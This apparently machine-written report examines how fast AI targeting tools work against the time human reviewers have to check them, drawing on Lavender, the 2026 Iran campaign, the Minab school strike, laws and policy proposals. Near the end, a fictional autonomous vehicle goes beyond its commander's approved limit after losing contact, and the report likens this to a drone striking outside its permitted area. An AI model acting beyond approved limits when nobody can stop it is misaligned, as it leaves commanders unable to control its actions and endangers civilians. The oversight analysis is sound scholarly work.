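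More time would have helped Petrov, because ground radars would have detected any real missiles within minutes. But his superiors needed those minutes for their own decision. The account depends heavily on Petrov's memory, and he admitted he had been far from certain. Still, his reasoning was sound, because a report of only five missiles is far more likely in a false alarm than in an all-out attack.

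Petrov did not have much more time than the captain of the Vincennes. The main difference was that Petrov checked the alarm against knowledge that had not come from the satellite. Three famous cases cannot show how often such checks work, because officers who wrongly dismiss a true warning, or correctly dismiss a minor false one, rarely become famous.

### The 20-second claim about Lavender

The best-known claim about hurried checking concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a report based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each marked person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Some retellings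 give a shorter time, such as "a few seconds" in Responsible Statecraft.

The army denied the account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. According to an article in the legal journal Justice, only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. That principle sets no minimum time for checking a target, so it would allow a 20-second check.

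Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds to check a recommendation were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Both accounts could be partly true. If commanders had decided that the system's rating was good enough for junior militants, an officer's final check could easily have taken 20 seconds. The short checks would then have resulted from an order rather than automation bias, and training officers to be more sceptical would not have changed them.

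The figures at least show how much labour a commander could save by accepting short checks. One officer could go through 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts at 20 seconds each, but would need 771 shifts at ten minutes each.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose again that ten people have to review 1,000 recommendations a day, or 100 each. The daily total is realistic, since Georgia Tech (2026) quotes the Washington Post's report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran.

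| Arrangement | Time for each recommendation |
|---|---|
| Ten reviewers at work round the clock | 14.4 minutes |
| Ten reviewers, one eight-hour shift each | 4.8 minutes |
| The same, with a quarter of the shift lost to breaks and handovers | 3.6 minutes |
| The same eight-hour shifts without losses, with two reviewers checking every recommendation | 2.4 minutes each |

Nobody can work round the clock, so staffing the first row takes 30 people in three shifts. The averages also assume that recommendations arrive at a steady rate. If half of them arrive within two hours, ten reviewers have 2.4 minutes for each. If they take longer, a queue forms and some targets move before anyone looks at them.

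A reviewer may be able to compare a recent picture with the label and look up the rules of engagement in 4.8 minutes. But if a proper check takes ten minutes, the ten reviewers can complete only 480 of the 1,000 checks in their shifts, and completing them all would take 21 reviewers. Extra time achieves little if the reviewer looks at the same outdated record as the software, which may have happened with the school in Minab.

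Reviewers' attention matters as much as their time. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 per shift will see five bad ones, or about one every hour and a half. After approving 19 in a row, the reviewer may well expect the twentieth to be fine. More accurate software reduces the number of errors but strengthens this expectation. If 1% were wrong, the reviewer would see one bad recommendation per shift.

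### Remedies and their cost in time

Training is attractive because it takes no time away from the decision. The West Point result suggests that it may work, and the Patriot case suggests that the wrong kind can teach people to trust a machine too much. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that doctors practise in simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. An armed force could do the same by planting false tracks in exercises and recording how many each reviewer catches. This would also give commanders an error rate for their own staff, which they can only guess at now.

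Displaying the software's uncertainty has had mixed results. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was labelled as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was labelled as still in testing, while the public responded almost the same way to both. It was sensible of the cadets to give more weight to the tested adviser, but this could not help them in the experiment because the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

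Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement. The best policy in the experiment was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones. A headquarters that wants a person to approve every strike could still have reviewers spend more time on the uncertain cases. For example, a reviewer with eight hours to check 100 recommendations might spend three minutes on each of the 80 the AI is most confident about and 12 minutes on each of the other 20. If the software were overconfident, however, this would steer reviewers away from its worst mistakes.

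Explanations do not reliably help people check recommendations. They made the Israeli participants more willing to act on the software's advice, which helps only when the software is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A reviewer with little time may find the date of a building's latest picture more useful than a paragraph on why the building is a target.

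A forced pause stops reviewers from clicking at once, but they may just wait for it to end. It probably works better if they have to do something during it. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this on student teachers in China, who chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. In those cases, students who recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's had 1.9 times the odds of ending with the right one, compared with students who saw the AI's first. If 40% of students who saw the AI's answer first were right, for example, about 56% of those who recorded their own first would be. When the advice was good, judging first made no statistically clear difference, though the result doesn't rule out a moderate loss.

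The students were not under military time pressure, and a targeting officer usually looks at a building only because the software has recommended it. But the software could show the pictures and reports without its label and have the officer identify the building. At 30 seconds each, this would take 50 minutes of a shift with 100 recommendations. A ship's captain with 15 seconds to decide would not have time for it.

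An independent second review can catch many more errors, but only if reviewers still have time to check properly. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer with 4.8 minutes for each misses 20% of the errors, so ten get through. A second independent reviewer who also misses 20% would cut that to two. But if the same ten people review every recommendation twice, each check lasts only 2.4 minutes. If the hurry raises each reviewer's miss rate to 45%, about ten errors get through, as many as with a single review. Reserving the second review for the 200 recommendations with the most civilians nearby would leave four minutes for each check.

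As with sensors and AI agents, adding a second reviewer helps less if both make the same mistakes. This can happen if they rely on the same database or if the second can see that the first has approved the recommendation. The second reviewer should therefore use a different source where possible and decide before seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

Someone also has to act on a disagreement. According to the Navy's inquiry, an officer on the Vincennes said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the remark, but the crew kept reporting a descending fighter. If a rule had required rechecking the altitude after any such doubt, the check would have taken a few seconds of the 3 minutes and 40 seconds the captain had.

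## What did the 2026 Iran campaign show about speed and verification?

The pressure to skip a check may be greatest on the first day of a war, when commanders want to hit as much as possible before the enemy reacts. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets.

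This amounts to an average of one target every 86 seconds on the first day. The average doesn't measure how long officers spent on each decision, because many people worked in parallel and analysts had prepared many of the targets long before. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports of about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours. If both totals are right, the pace then fell from about 1,250 targets a day to about 235.

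### What AI contributed

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said AI tools cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds. According to Klare, the language model in the Maven Smart System could list targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

The number of targets that AI found is not publicly known. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day, while Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that xAI's Grok generated 2,000 of the first 5,000. "Suggested" could mean that the software spotted a launcher in new imagery or picked a building from a list that analysts had compiled years earlier. In the second case, the software saves time but passes on any mistakes in the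 list.

The Pentagon has not published how long officers spent on each target or how many targets they rejected. Defense One notes that Pentagon policy still required people to select every target, but without those figures outsiders cannot tell how much checking that involved.

The pace did not bring a quick victory. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Cooper had told Washington in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, according to Axios. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military success. Officers have credited the speed with stopping Iran from rebuilding what it lost, and nobody can know how a slower campaign would have gone. But if the list was running out by July, producing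 targets faster would have helped little after that.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The site also gained three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies CENTCOM with target data, still listed the building as part of the base. CENTCOM officers reportedly took the coordinates from that record without comparing it with current images.

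The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. In a letter, Senator Tim Kaine's office also complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target.

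In a Sky documentary that Woodcock and Dorsey summarise, a former DIA analyst described a wider backlog of target reviews. The agency's rules required a review of each developed target every three to five years, but many records went much longer without one. The analyst also alleged that senior staff knew this and considered it acceptable. This is one person's account, though it fits what reporters have found about Minab.

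The most serious claim about the final days before the strike is that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on sites in Iran was badly out of date. Cohen, in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that the platform in which officers prepare targets displayed these warnings and that the commanders approved the strikes despite them. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The sources are anonymous. They described warnings about old data in general and did not say that anyone had told the commanders about a school.

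Targeting doctrine also includes an optional step called vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

The number of missiles is also uncertain. Just Security describes three impacts, the second on a prayer room where the principal had gathered the surviving pupils. Other accounts mention two missiles, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still listed the number as unknown in July. The number matters when assessing speed because a pause after the first impact could have given somebody a chance to stop the rest, unless the crew had launched them all together.

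Early death tolls were higher than later ones. Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 in March, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The local prosecutor's final count, in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) cites 157 dead, 123 of them children. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) reports at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. The true death toll is therefore probably close to 156 or 157.

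### The unreleased inquiry

The military knew early that it was probably responsible. According to Cohen, analysts finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, and both pointed to an American strike. By 11 March the New York Times had reported the preliminary finding about outdated data. An officer from outside CENTCOM investigated and submitted findings in April. In May, Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

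CNN's sources also said that nobody had ordered the third stage of the assessment, in which DIA analysts normally go through all the imagery and other intelligence on a strike. An American official replied that the independent investigation replaced this stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of the sources disagreed. According to the sources, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. If so, commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not use that information to avoid a similar mistake.

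In September, news sites reported that the inquiry had found a series of preventable failures. These reports draw on a Bloomberg investigation, for which reporters spoke to officials involved in the unreleased review. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) and Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026) both summarise that investigation, so they do not confirm each other. Erfan's headline also overstates the finding, because the officials named overreliance on AI as only one cause, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

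According to Erfan's summary, the Pentagon had cut the CENTCOM team that works to prevent civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody with that job reviewed the site in Minab. Maven had shortened work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for the school.

Bloomberg reported in October that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. The public therefore knows about the causes mainly from officials who spoke to reporters, often anonymously.

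In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The first finding is compatible with the reports about old data, since officers who believed the building belonged to the base would have aimed at it. Just Security, using only the preliminary findings, had considered a war crimes case unlikely to succeed without proof of intent, and thought a charge of dereliction of duty more realistic. The State Department said it did not find the UN report credible.

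### Was AI to blame?

As early as March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target, probably from a list CENTCOM had maintained for years. The military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Human analysts had overlooked the new walls, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so software that searched the internet might well have prevented the strike.

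This explains how the wrong label got on the list, but not why it was still there on the day of the strike. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers usually recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack and can ask for software to compare old and new images. The sources did not know whether anyone had asked for that comparison in Minab, and they spoke months before CNN reported the bypassed warnings.

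Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI may not have created the error, but argue that it carried the error into a strike faster and with fewer chances for a person to notice. Just Security adds that if Maven reused the old label without checking it, the software may have made a ten-year-old mistake look like fresh analysis.

The best evidence for this view is Bloomberg's report that staff expected Maven to warn them. That would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its deficiencies. The company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The addition suggests that the software lacked such a check before the strike, but it is not evidence that anyone had promised one.

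The main difficulty for those who blame tempo is that the wrong label survived for about ten years, most of them without any hurry. Slow processes have produced the same kind of mistake. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map. The reported failures in Minab differ in how much a slower pace would have helped:

| Reported failure | Reported by | Would more time alone have helped? |
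|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note stayed in an unconnected tool | The Decoder, from the Los Angeles Times | Only if somebody searched that tool or looked at a new image |
| Reviewers kept confirming the old record | The Decoder; Senator Kaine's office | Probably not, since they had years |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Cohen | Probably, if they used the time to have the data checked |
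| Staff expected Maven to flag old data | Erfan, from Bloomberg | Not while they believed the software had checked |
| One person was left in the civilian harm team | Erfan, from Bloomberg | A little, but one person cannot check 1,000 targets in a few days |

The third row is the strongest evidence that haste contributed to the strike, but it is not evidence against AI in particular, because commanders in a rush could have bypassed the same warnings with older software. How much AI contributed depends partly on whether commanders would have tried to hit 1,000 targets in a day without it, and no public document shows whether they would have.

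The deadline came from an order to begin an extensive assault in the last days of February, so most of the time pressure was induced. Some targets did require speed. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who was killed in the first day's strikes, could have moved at any time, whereas naval bases were fixed targets. Commanders may have wanted to hit the bases simultaneously so that Iran could not strike back from them, but that would have been a reason to finish the checks before the attack, not to skip them.

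### The contrast with Midnight Hammer

Burak Oktenli's *The Hour That Worked* (RUSI, 2026) compares Epic Fury with Operation Midnight Hammer, an American operation eight months earlier. On the night of 21 June 2025, seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 bombs of 30,000 pounds each on two Iranian nuclear sites, Fordow and Natanz, in about 25 minutes, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third, Isfahan. The pilots carried out choices that planners had made and tested over years, such as which bomb to use against a bunker under a mountain and how many to drop.

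Oktenli argues that an attack can be fast if people have made the difficult decisions beforehand. In Midnight Hammer, planners confirmed every pairing of weapon and target before the bombers left. In Epic Fury, according to Oktenli, shrinking the targeting cycle to seconds removed the time when someone would have checked whether the data on the school was still accurate.

The "seconds" come from Cooper's descriptions of how AI speeds up staff processes. In a March briefing, for example, he said the tools helped "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". He did not say that officers approved strikes in seconds, and Albergotti's sources describe a normal review period of one or two days. CNN's reporting also suggests a somewhat different failure from the one Oktenli describes. The process prompted officers to check, but they could ignore the prompt.

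One of two objections Oktenli considers is that Midnight Hammer was easier because it involved a few sites that the United States had watched for years. Oktenli concedes that this explains part of the difference, but replies that the school was not hard to find either, and that nothing forced anyone to ask whether nine-year-old data was still correct. This is a good answer as far as the type of target goes, since the building in Minab, like Fordow, was a fixed site that the military had known about for years.

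The reply is less convincing about scale. Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare a recent image of each target with the record. Checking three sites would take an hour and a half. Checking the thousand first-day targets would take 500 hours, or a little over three working days for 20 analysts, and checking all 13,000 would take the same team more than 40 working days. A moderately sized staff could therefore have checked the first-day targets with a few days' notice, but the whole campaign would have required many more people or help from software. If software could reliably pick out the 10% of records that looked doubtful, checking those for the first day would take 50 hours, but the staff would depend on the software not to miss a school among the other 90%.

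Midnight Hammer's clean record is also weak evidence for its method, because with only three sites to attack, a force with a poor checking process would probably hit no wrong target either. If one target in 100 were wrong, an attack on three sites would have a 97% chance of hitting no wrong target. If one in ten were wrong, the chance would still be 73%.

The other objection is that no military can script every operation in advance. Oktenli agrees, and asks only that every operation include a point where somebody validates the data, in a decision that others can later inspect. That requirement is hard to dispute for buildings and other fixed targets, which an analyst can check weeks ahead and again shortly before the strike. It is more difficult to apply to a missile launcher that appeared five minutes ago, because there may be no record to validate. The analyst would have to check what the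 sensors show now, and the launcher may leave before the check is finished.

### Errors per day and errors per target

One strike cannot show whether AI made the campaign more or less accurate than a slower one, because that comparison requires the share of wrong targets in each. Suppose a staff working by hand approves 100 targets a day and gets 2% of them wrong, while a staff with AI approves 1,000 and gets 1% wrong. The second staff makes ten mistakes a day instead of two, although its error rate is half as high. But if both eventually strike the same 13,000 targets, the slower staff makes 260 mistakes and the faster one makes 130. Whether the software reduces harm therefore depends partly on whether commanders use it to finish a fixed list sooner or to strike targets they would otherwise have left alone.

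The UN mission examined a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd as well as the one in Minab, and the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) puts the civilian deaths in the two attacks at 178 or more. The White House said every target in the campaign was a legitimate military one, while the New York Times and others documented damage to civilian buildings. None of these reports gives an error rate for the 13,000 targets or identifies which of them came from AI.

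Even a known error rate would be hard to attribute to the software. Between earlier American campaigns and this one, the military began using language models, the pace of operations rose, and the Pentagon cut the staff who worked on civilian harm. Any of these changes could have raised the error rate, while better sensors or weapons could have lowered it.

The Pentagon could still use its own records to estimate how often its targets were wrong. If analysts checked 1,000 randomly chosen targets and found that 2% were wrong, the rate for the whole campaign would probably be within a percentage point of that. They could then compare error rates between targets the software suggested and those from older lists, and between hurried approvals and slower ones.

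Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Lewis has found that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and he expects AI to speed up such errors if it merely copies the way staffs work now. A review would have to include strikes that drew no complaints, because if a missile hits a former barracks that is now an empty warehouse, the data was just as wrong as in Minab, but reporters are unlikely to hear about it.

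## What human oversight is required, and which arrangements work at which speed?

Officers have a legal duty to check a target before they strike it. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Attackers may aim only at military objectives. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. If they doubt whether a building such as a school serves a military purpose, they must presume it does not.

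The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty, but most states regard the duties to distinguish, verify and cancel as customary law, which binds every country. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions. Officers may use software to check a target, but the legal duty stays with the people who plan and decide.

### How much checking is feasible?

Many states that joined the treaty define "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The amount of checking the law requires therefore depends on the time available. A captain with 15 seconds to decide can check a missile's speed and course and little else. A headquarters that has had a naval base on its target list for years has time to compare its record of the base with new images, so the law requires it to do so.

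The treaty does not directly address whether commanders can rely on a shortage of time they created themselves. Woodcock and Dorsey see a risk that fast campaigns will gradually lower the standard. If every force approves strikes in a minute, a one-minute check may come to seem reasonable, and deaths that a longer check would have prevented may be seen as accidents. They argue that a high tempo does not release a force from its duties.

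The treaty's wording supports them, because the duty to verify applies to people who plan an attack as well as those who launch it. A planner who sets the pace also determines how much checking is possible. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. They have to do that long before an attack. The committee still advised against prosecuting anyone for bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because commanders had received wrong information from another agency. A force can therefore fail in its duties without any one officer committing a crime.

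A commander could reply that speed has military value and that the law takes military circumstances into account. But a self-made shortage of time is a weak excuse for striking fixed targets unchecked. Suppose the plan is to surprise the enemy by hitting 1,000 buildings on the first day, and analysts can check only 600 before then. The force can strike those 600 on time and hold back the other 400 until someone has checked them. The enemy may move equipment out in the meantime, but the buildings will still be there. The excuse is stronger for a missile launcher that may drive off. No international court appears to have ruled on a case in which AI set the pace, so lawyers could still disagree about this.

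Amoroso and colleagues also argue, about Gaza, that an army breaks the law if it knows its software is wrong about 10% of the people it marks, as anonymous officers said of Lavender, because it is then virtually certain to attack people it may not lawfully attack. The Israeli army denies the officers' account. If that certainty alone were enough to break the law, a force with a far lower error rate would break it too. With one error per 1,000 strikes, it should expect about 13 wrong strikes in 13,000, and no checking process is perfect. The legal case is stronger if officers knew about the errors and skipped a check that could have caught them.

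The duty to cancel also takes time to carry out. A cruise missile that flies 800 km at 240 metres per second arrives after about 56 minutes. If an analyst discovers after 20 minutes that the target is a school, the force has about 36 minutes to reach the crew and divert the missile, provided the missile can receive new orders in flight. The duty begins only when the error becomes apparent, so a display that hides conflicting evidence can keep officers from cancelling an attack when they otherwise would have.

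### Does American policy cover decision support?

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under the directive, the people who command and operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. According to the Congressional Research Service, people can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and need not control it by hand. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the directive's phrase has lacked a clear definition.

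The directive already allows for short decision windows. Senior officials normally have to review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use. The U.S. Department of Defense exempts from these reviews certain human-supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The rule on human judgement still applies to these weapons.

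Software that only recommends targets is not a weapon under the directive, so a ranking function that is covered as part of a missile system is apparently not covered on a headquarters computer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides what to strike as a weapon system. This would bring tools like Maven under review, but it could delay corrections. Developers in the Air Force's experiments changed their tools from one day to the next, and a full weapons review of each change would take far longer than making it.

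The policy is also under revision. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable and requires that people be able to monitor military AI and take corrective action, but it sets no minimum time for them to do so.

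Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire, including incidents involving systems that recommend targets. The Pentagon has told the public little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The Pentagon's wider AI policy favours speed. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI strategy he issued that day includes a project to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

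### A supplier's attempt to set limits

Hegseth's order led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude was then part of Maven. The company refused contract changes that would have removed its limits on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. Liang reports that the Pentagon took unprecedented coercive action against the company in February and March. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI.

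The June memorandum went further, requiring agencies to make sure that no company can block or disable AI that the military depends on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, with waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the rule on ending contracts as largely a response to the dispute.

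Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented Claude from recommending a target to an officer who then approved the strike. The limit on weapons also depended on the term "autonomous weapons." *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) observes that no one can agree on what that term means.

The Pentagon argues, with good reason, that elected governments should set the rules for war, and a commander cannot base plans on a tool that a company might switch off. A developer may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, which is a reason to let it refuse uses it considers unsafe. But one company's refusal achieves little if the buyer can switch to another company's model, and Maven was also using xAI's Grok during the Iran campaign.

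### The bills and the September hearing

Congress is considering rules that would apply to every supplier. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, who calls this a "big change". Clark is concerned that nobody can easily see how software reached its plan, whereas a human planning team includes many specialists who check each other's work. Bill Bender, a retired general, supports oversight but warns that the restrictions may be hard to loosen quickly enough as the software improves.

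The Senate committee's version is more detailed, and several senators have introduced bills of their own. Just Security compares them:

| Proposal | Main requirement | Effect on a hurried decision |
|---|---|---|
| House defence bill | Extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support | Depends on rules that the Pentagon would still have to write |
| Senate defence bill | Let commanders understand, supervise and stop systems used in targeting | A stop command helps only if someone has time to use it |
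| Schiff | Name an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, and have operators assess whether outputs are lawful | Operators would need time for the legal assessment |
| Gillibrand | Send uncertain or unusual outputs for extra human review | Saves time for doubtful cases, but misses errors the software is confident about |
| Kelly | Keep records of targeting decisions | Could show how long each check took, if the records include times |
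| Slotkin | Ban lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement, with a possible waiver if they make no more errors than trained people | Leaves most decision support alone |
| Kelly and Cotton | Study how AI affects people's skills | Could identify tasks that people need to keep practising |

The Senate committee based its text largely on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, although Liang reports that the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

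None of the proposals sets how much time a reviewer must have. Just Security asks whether people who must validate hundreds of recommendations in a hurry can exercise independent judgement at all. A legal minimum would be hard to choose, because ten minutes, for example, would be too long for a launcher about to drive off and too short for a building that nobody has examined for nine years. Congress could more easily require the military to record how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a target. Investigators could then see whether the pace a commander set had left time for a real check.

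House and Senate negotiators normally merge their versions of the defence bill, and the final votes usually come in December or January.

On 16 September, witnesses told a congressional hearing that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot pass legislation, hosted the hearing. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, an institute for governance and a university. The list includes no current Pentagon official, so the hearing mainly recorded outside criticism.

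### International texts

Most of the international texts are broad or concern autonomous weapons. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed in a non-binding resolution that international law applies to military AI. NATO's 2021 principles apply to all kinds of AI. They call for clear human responsibility and a way to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Neither text specifies how much time a person should have to review a recommendation.

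*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that a UN expert group on autonomous weapons has moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new wording allows different arrangements at different speeds, but a government could use it to call almost any arrangement appropriate.

The Red Cross made more specific recommendations in 2021. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target and on how long, where and on what scale forces use them, with people able to intervene in time. These limits apply only partly to decision support. A force can restrict a weapon to one area for one hour, but a mistaken label in a database may contribute to a strike years later.

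### Control or command?

Meaningful human control is the best-known proposal for keeping people responsible for the use of force. It has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues identify four common elements:

- Operators have the training and information to make an informed decision.
- They can intervene, and have enough time to do so.
- The system is predictable, reliable and well tested.
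- Somebody is accountable at every stage, from design to retirement.

Hepworth and colleagues object that close control defeats the purpose of an autonomous system. A vehicle that needs approval before every turn is barely autonomous, and an enemy can stop it by jamming the radio link. Supporters can reply that control need not be continuous. But if a person must be able to intervene at any moment, a broken link removes that control just when something may be going wrong.

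Amoroso and colleagues extend the idea to decision support. In their version, people must be able to judge whether the software's picture is true, form a considered view of its advice, estimate the consequences of acting on it, and reject it. They propose three measures:

- **Displays.** Interfaces should slow people down at the most serious decisions.
- **Responsibility.** Each person in the chain of command should know what they answer for.
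- **Training.** Users should learn to question the software as well as operate it.

They also describe an incentive that training alone may not change. An officer who wrongly overrides the software is personally blamed, while one who follows bad advice can blame the software. A commander could reduce this incentive by recording the reasons for refusing a recommendation and judging the officer on those reasons, even if the target turns out to have been valid.

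This proposal addresses the right problem, since a person can formally approve a strike without having judged anything. But a captain with 15 seconds can't slow down. No one can verify each of the thousands of detections behind a map either, so somebody still has to choose which ones need checking. Amoroso and colleagues also acknowledge that political conditions are unfavourable for the treaty they want.

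Under meaningful human command, a person sets the mission rather than approving each act. Hepworth and colleagues base this approach on mission command, in which a commander states an operation's purpose and limits and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. The term "meaningful human command" came from a 2023 paper by S. Kate Devitt, who compared the commander's instructions to the advance directives that patients write for their doctors.

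A fictional story illustrates the idea. An uncrewed vehicle taking a wounded soldier to hospital offers the commander three routes. The commander picks the partly covered one, puts concealment before speed, and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%, and carries on. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour without an answer. The commander approves the detour when it is already partly complete.

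Hepworth and colleagues regard this as the initiative a good subordinate would show. It may well have been the right decision for the patient. But the vehicle went beyond its approved limits when nobody could stop it, and the approval came too late to affect what it did. Suppose a drone with permission to strike within 5 km of a position loses its link and hits something 7 km away. The commander could approve that strike afterwards too, but approval would not help anyone the drone had killed by mistake.

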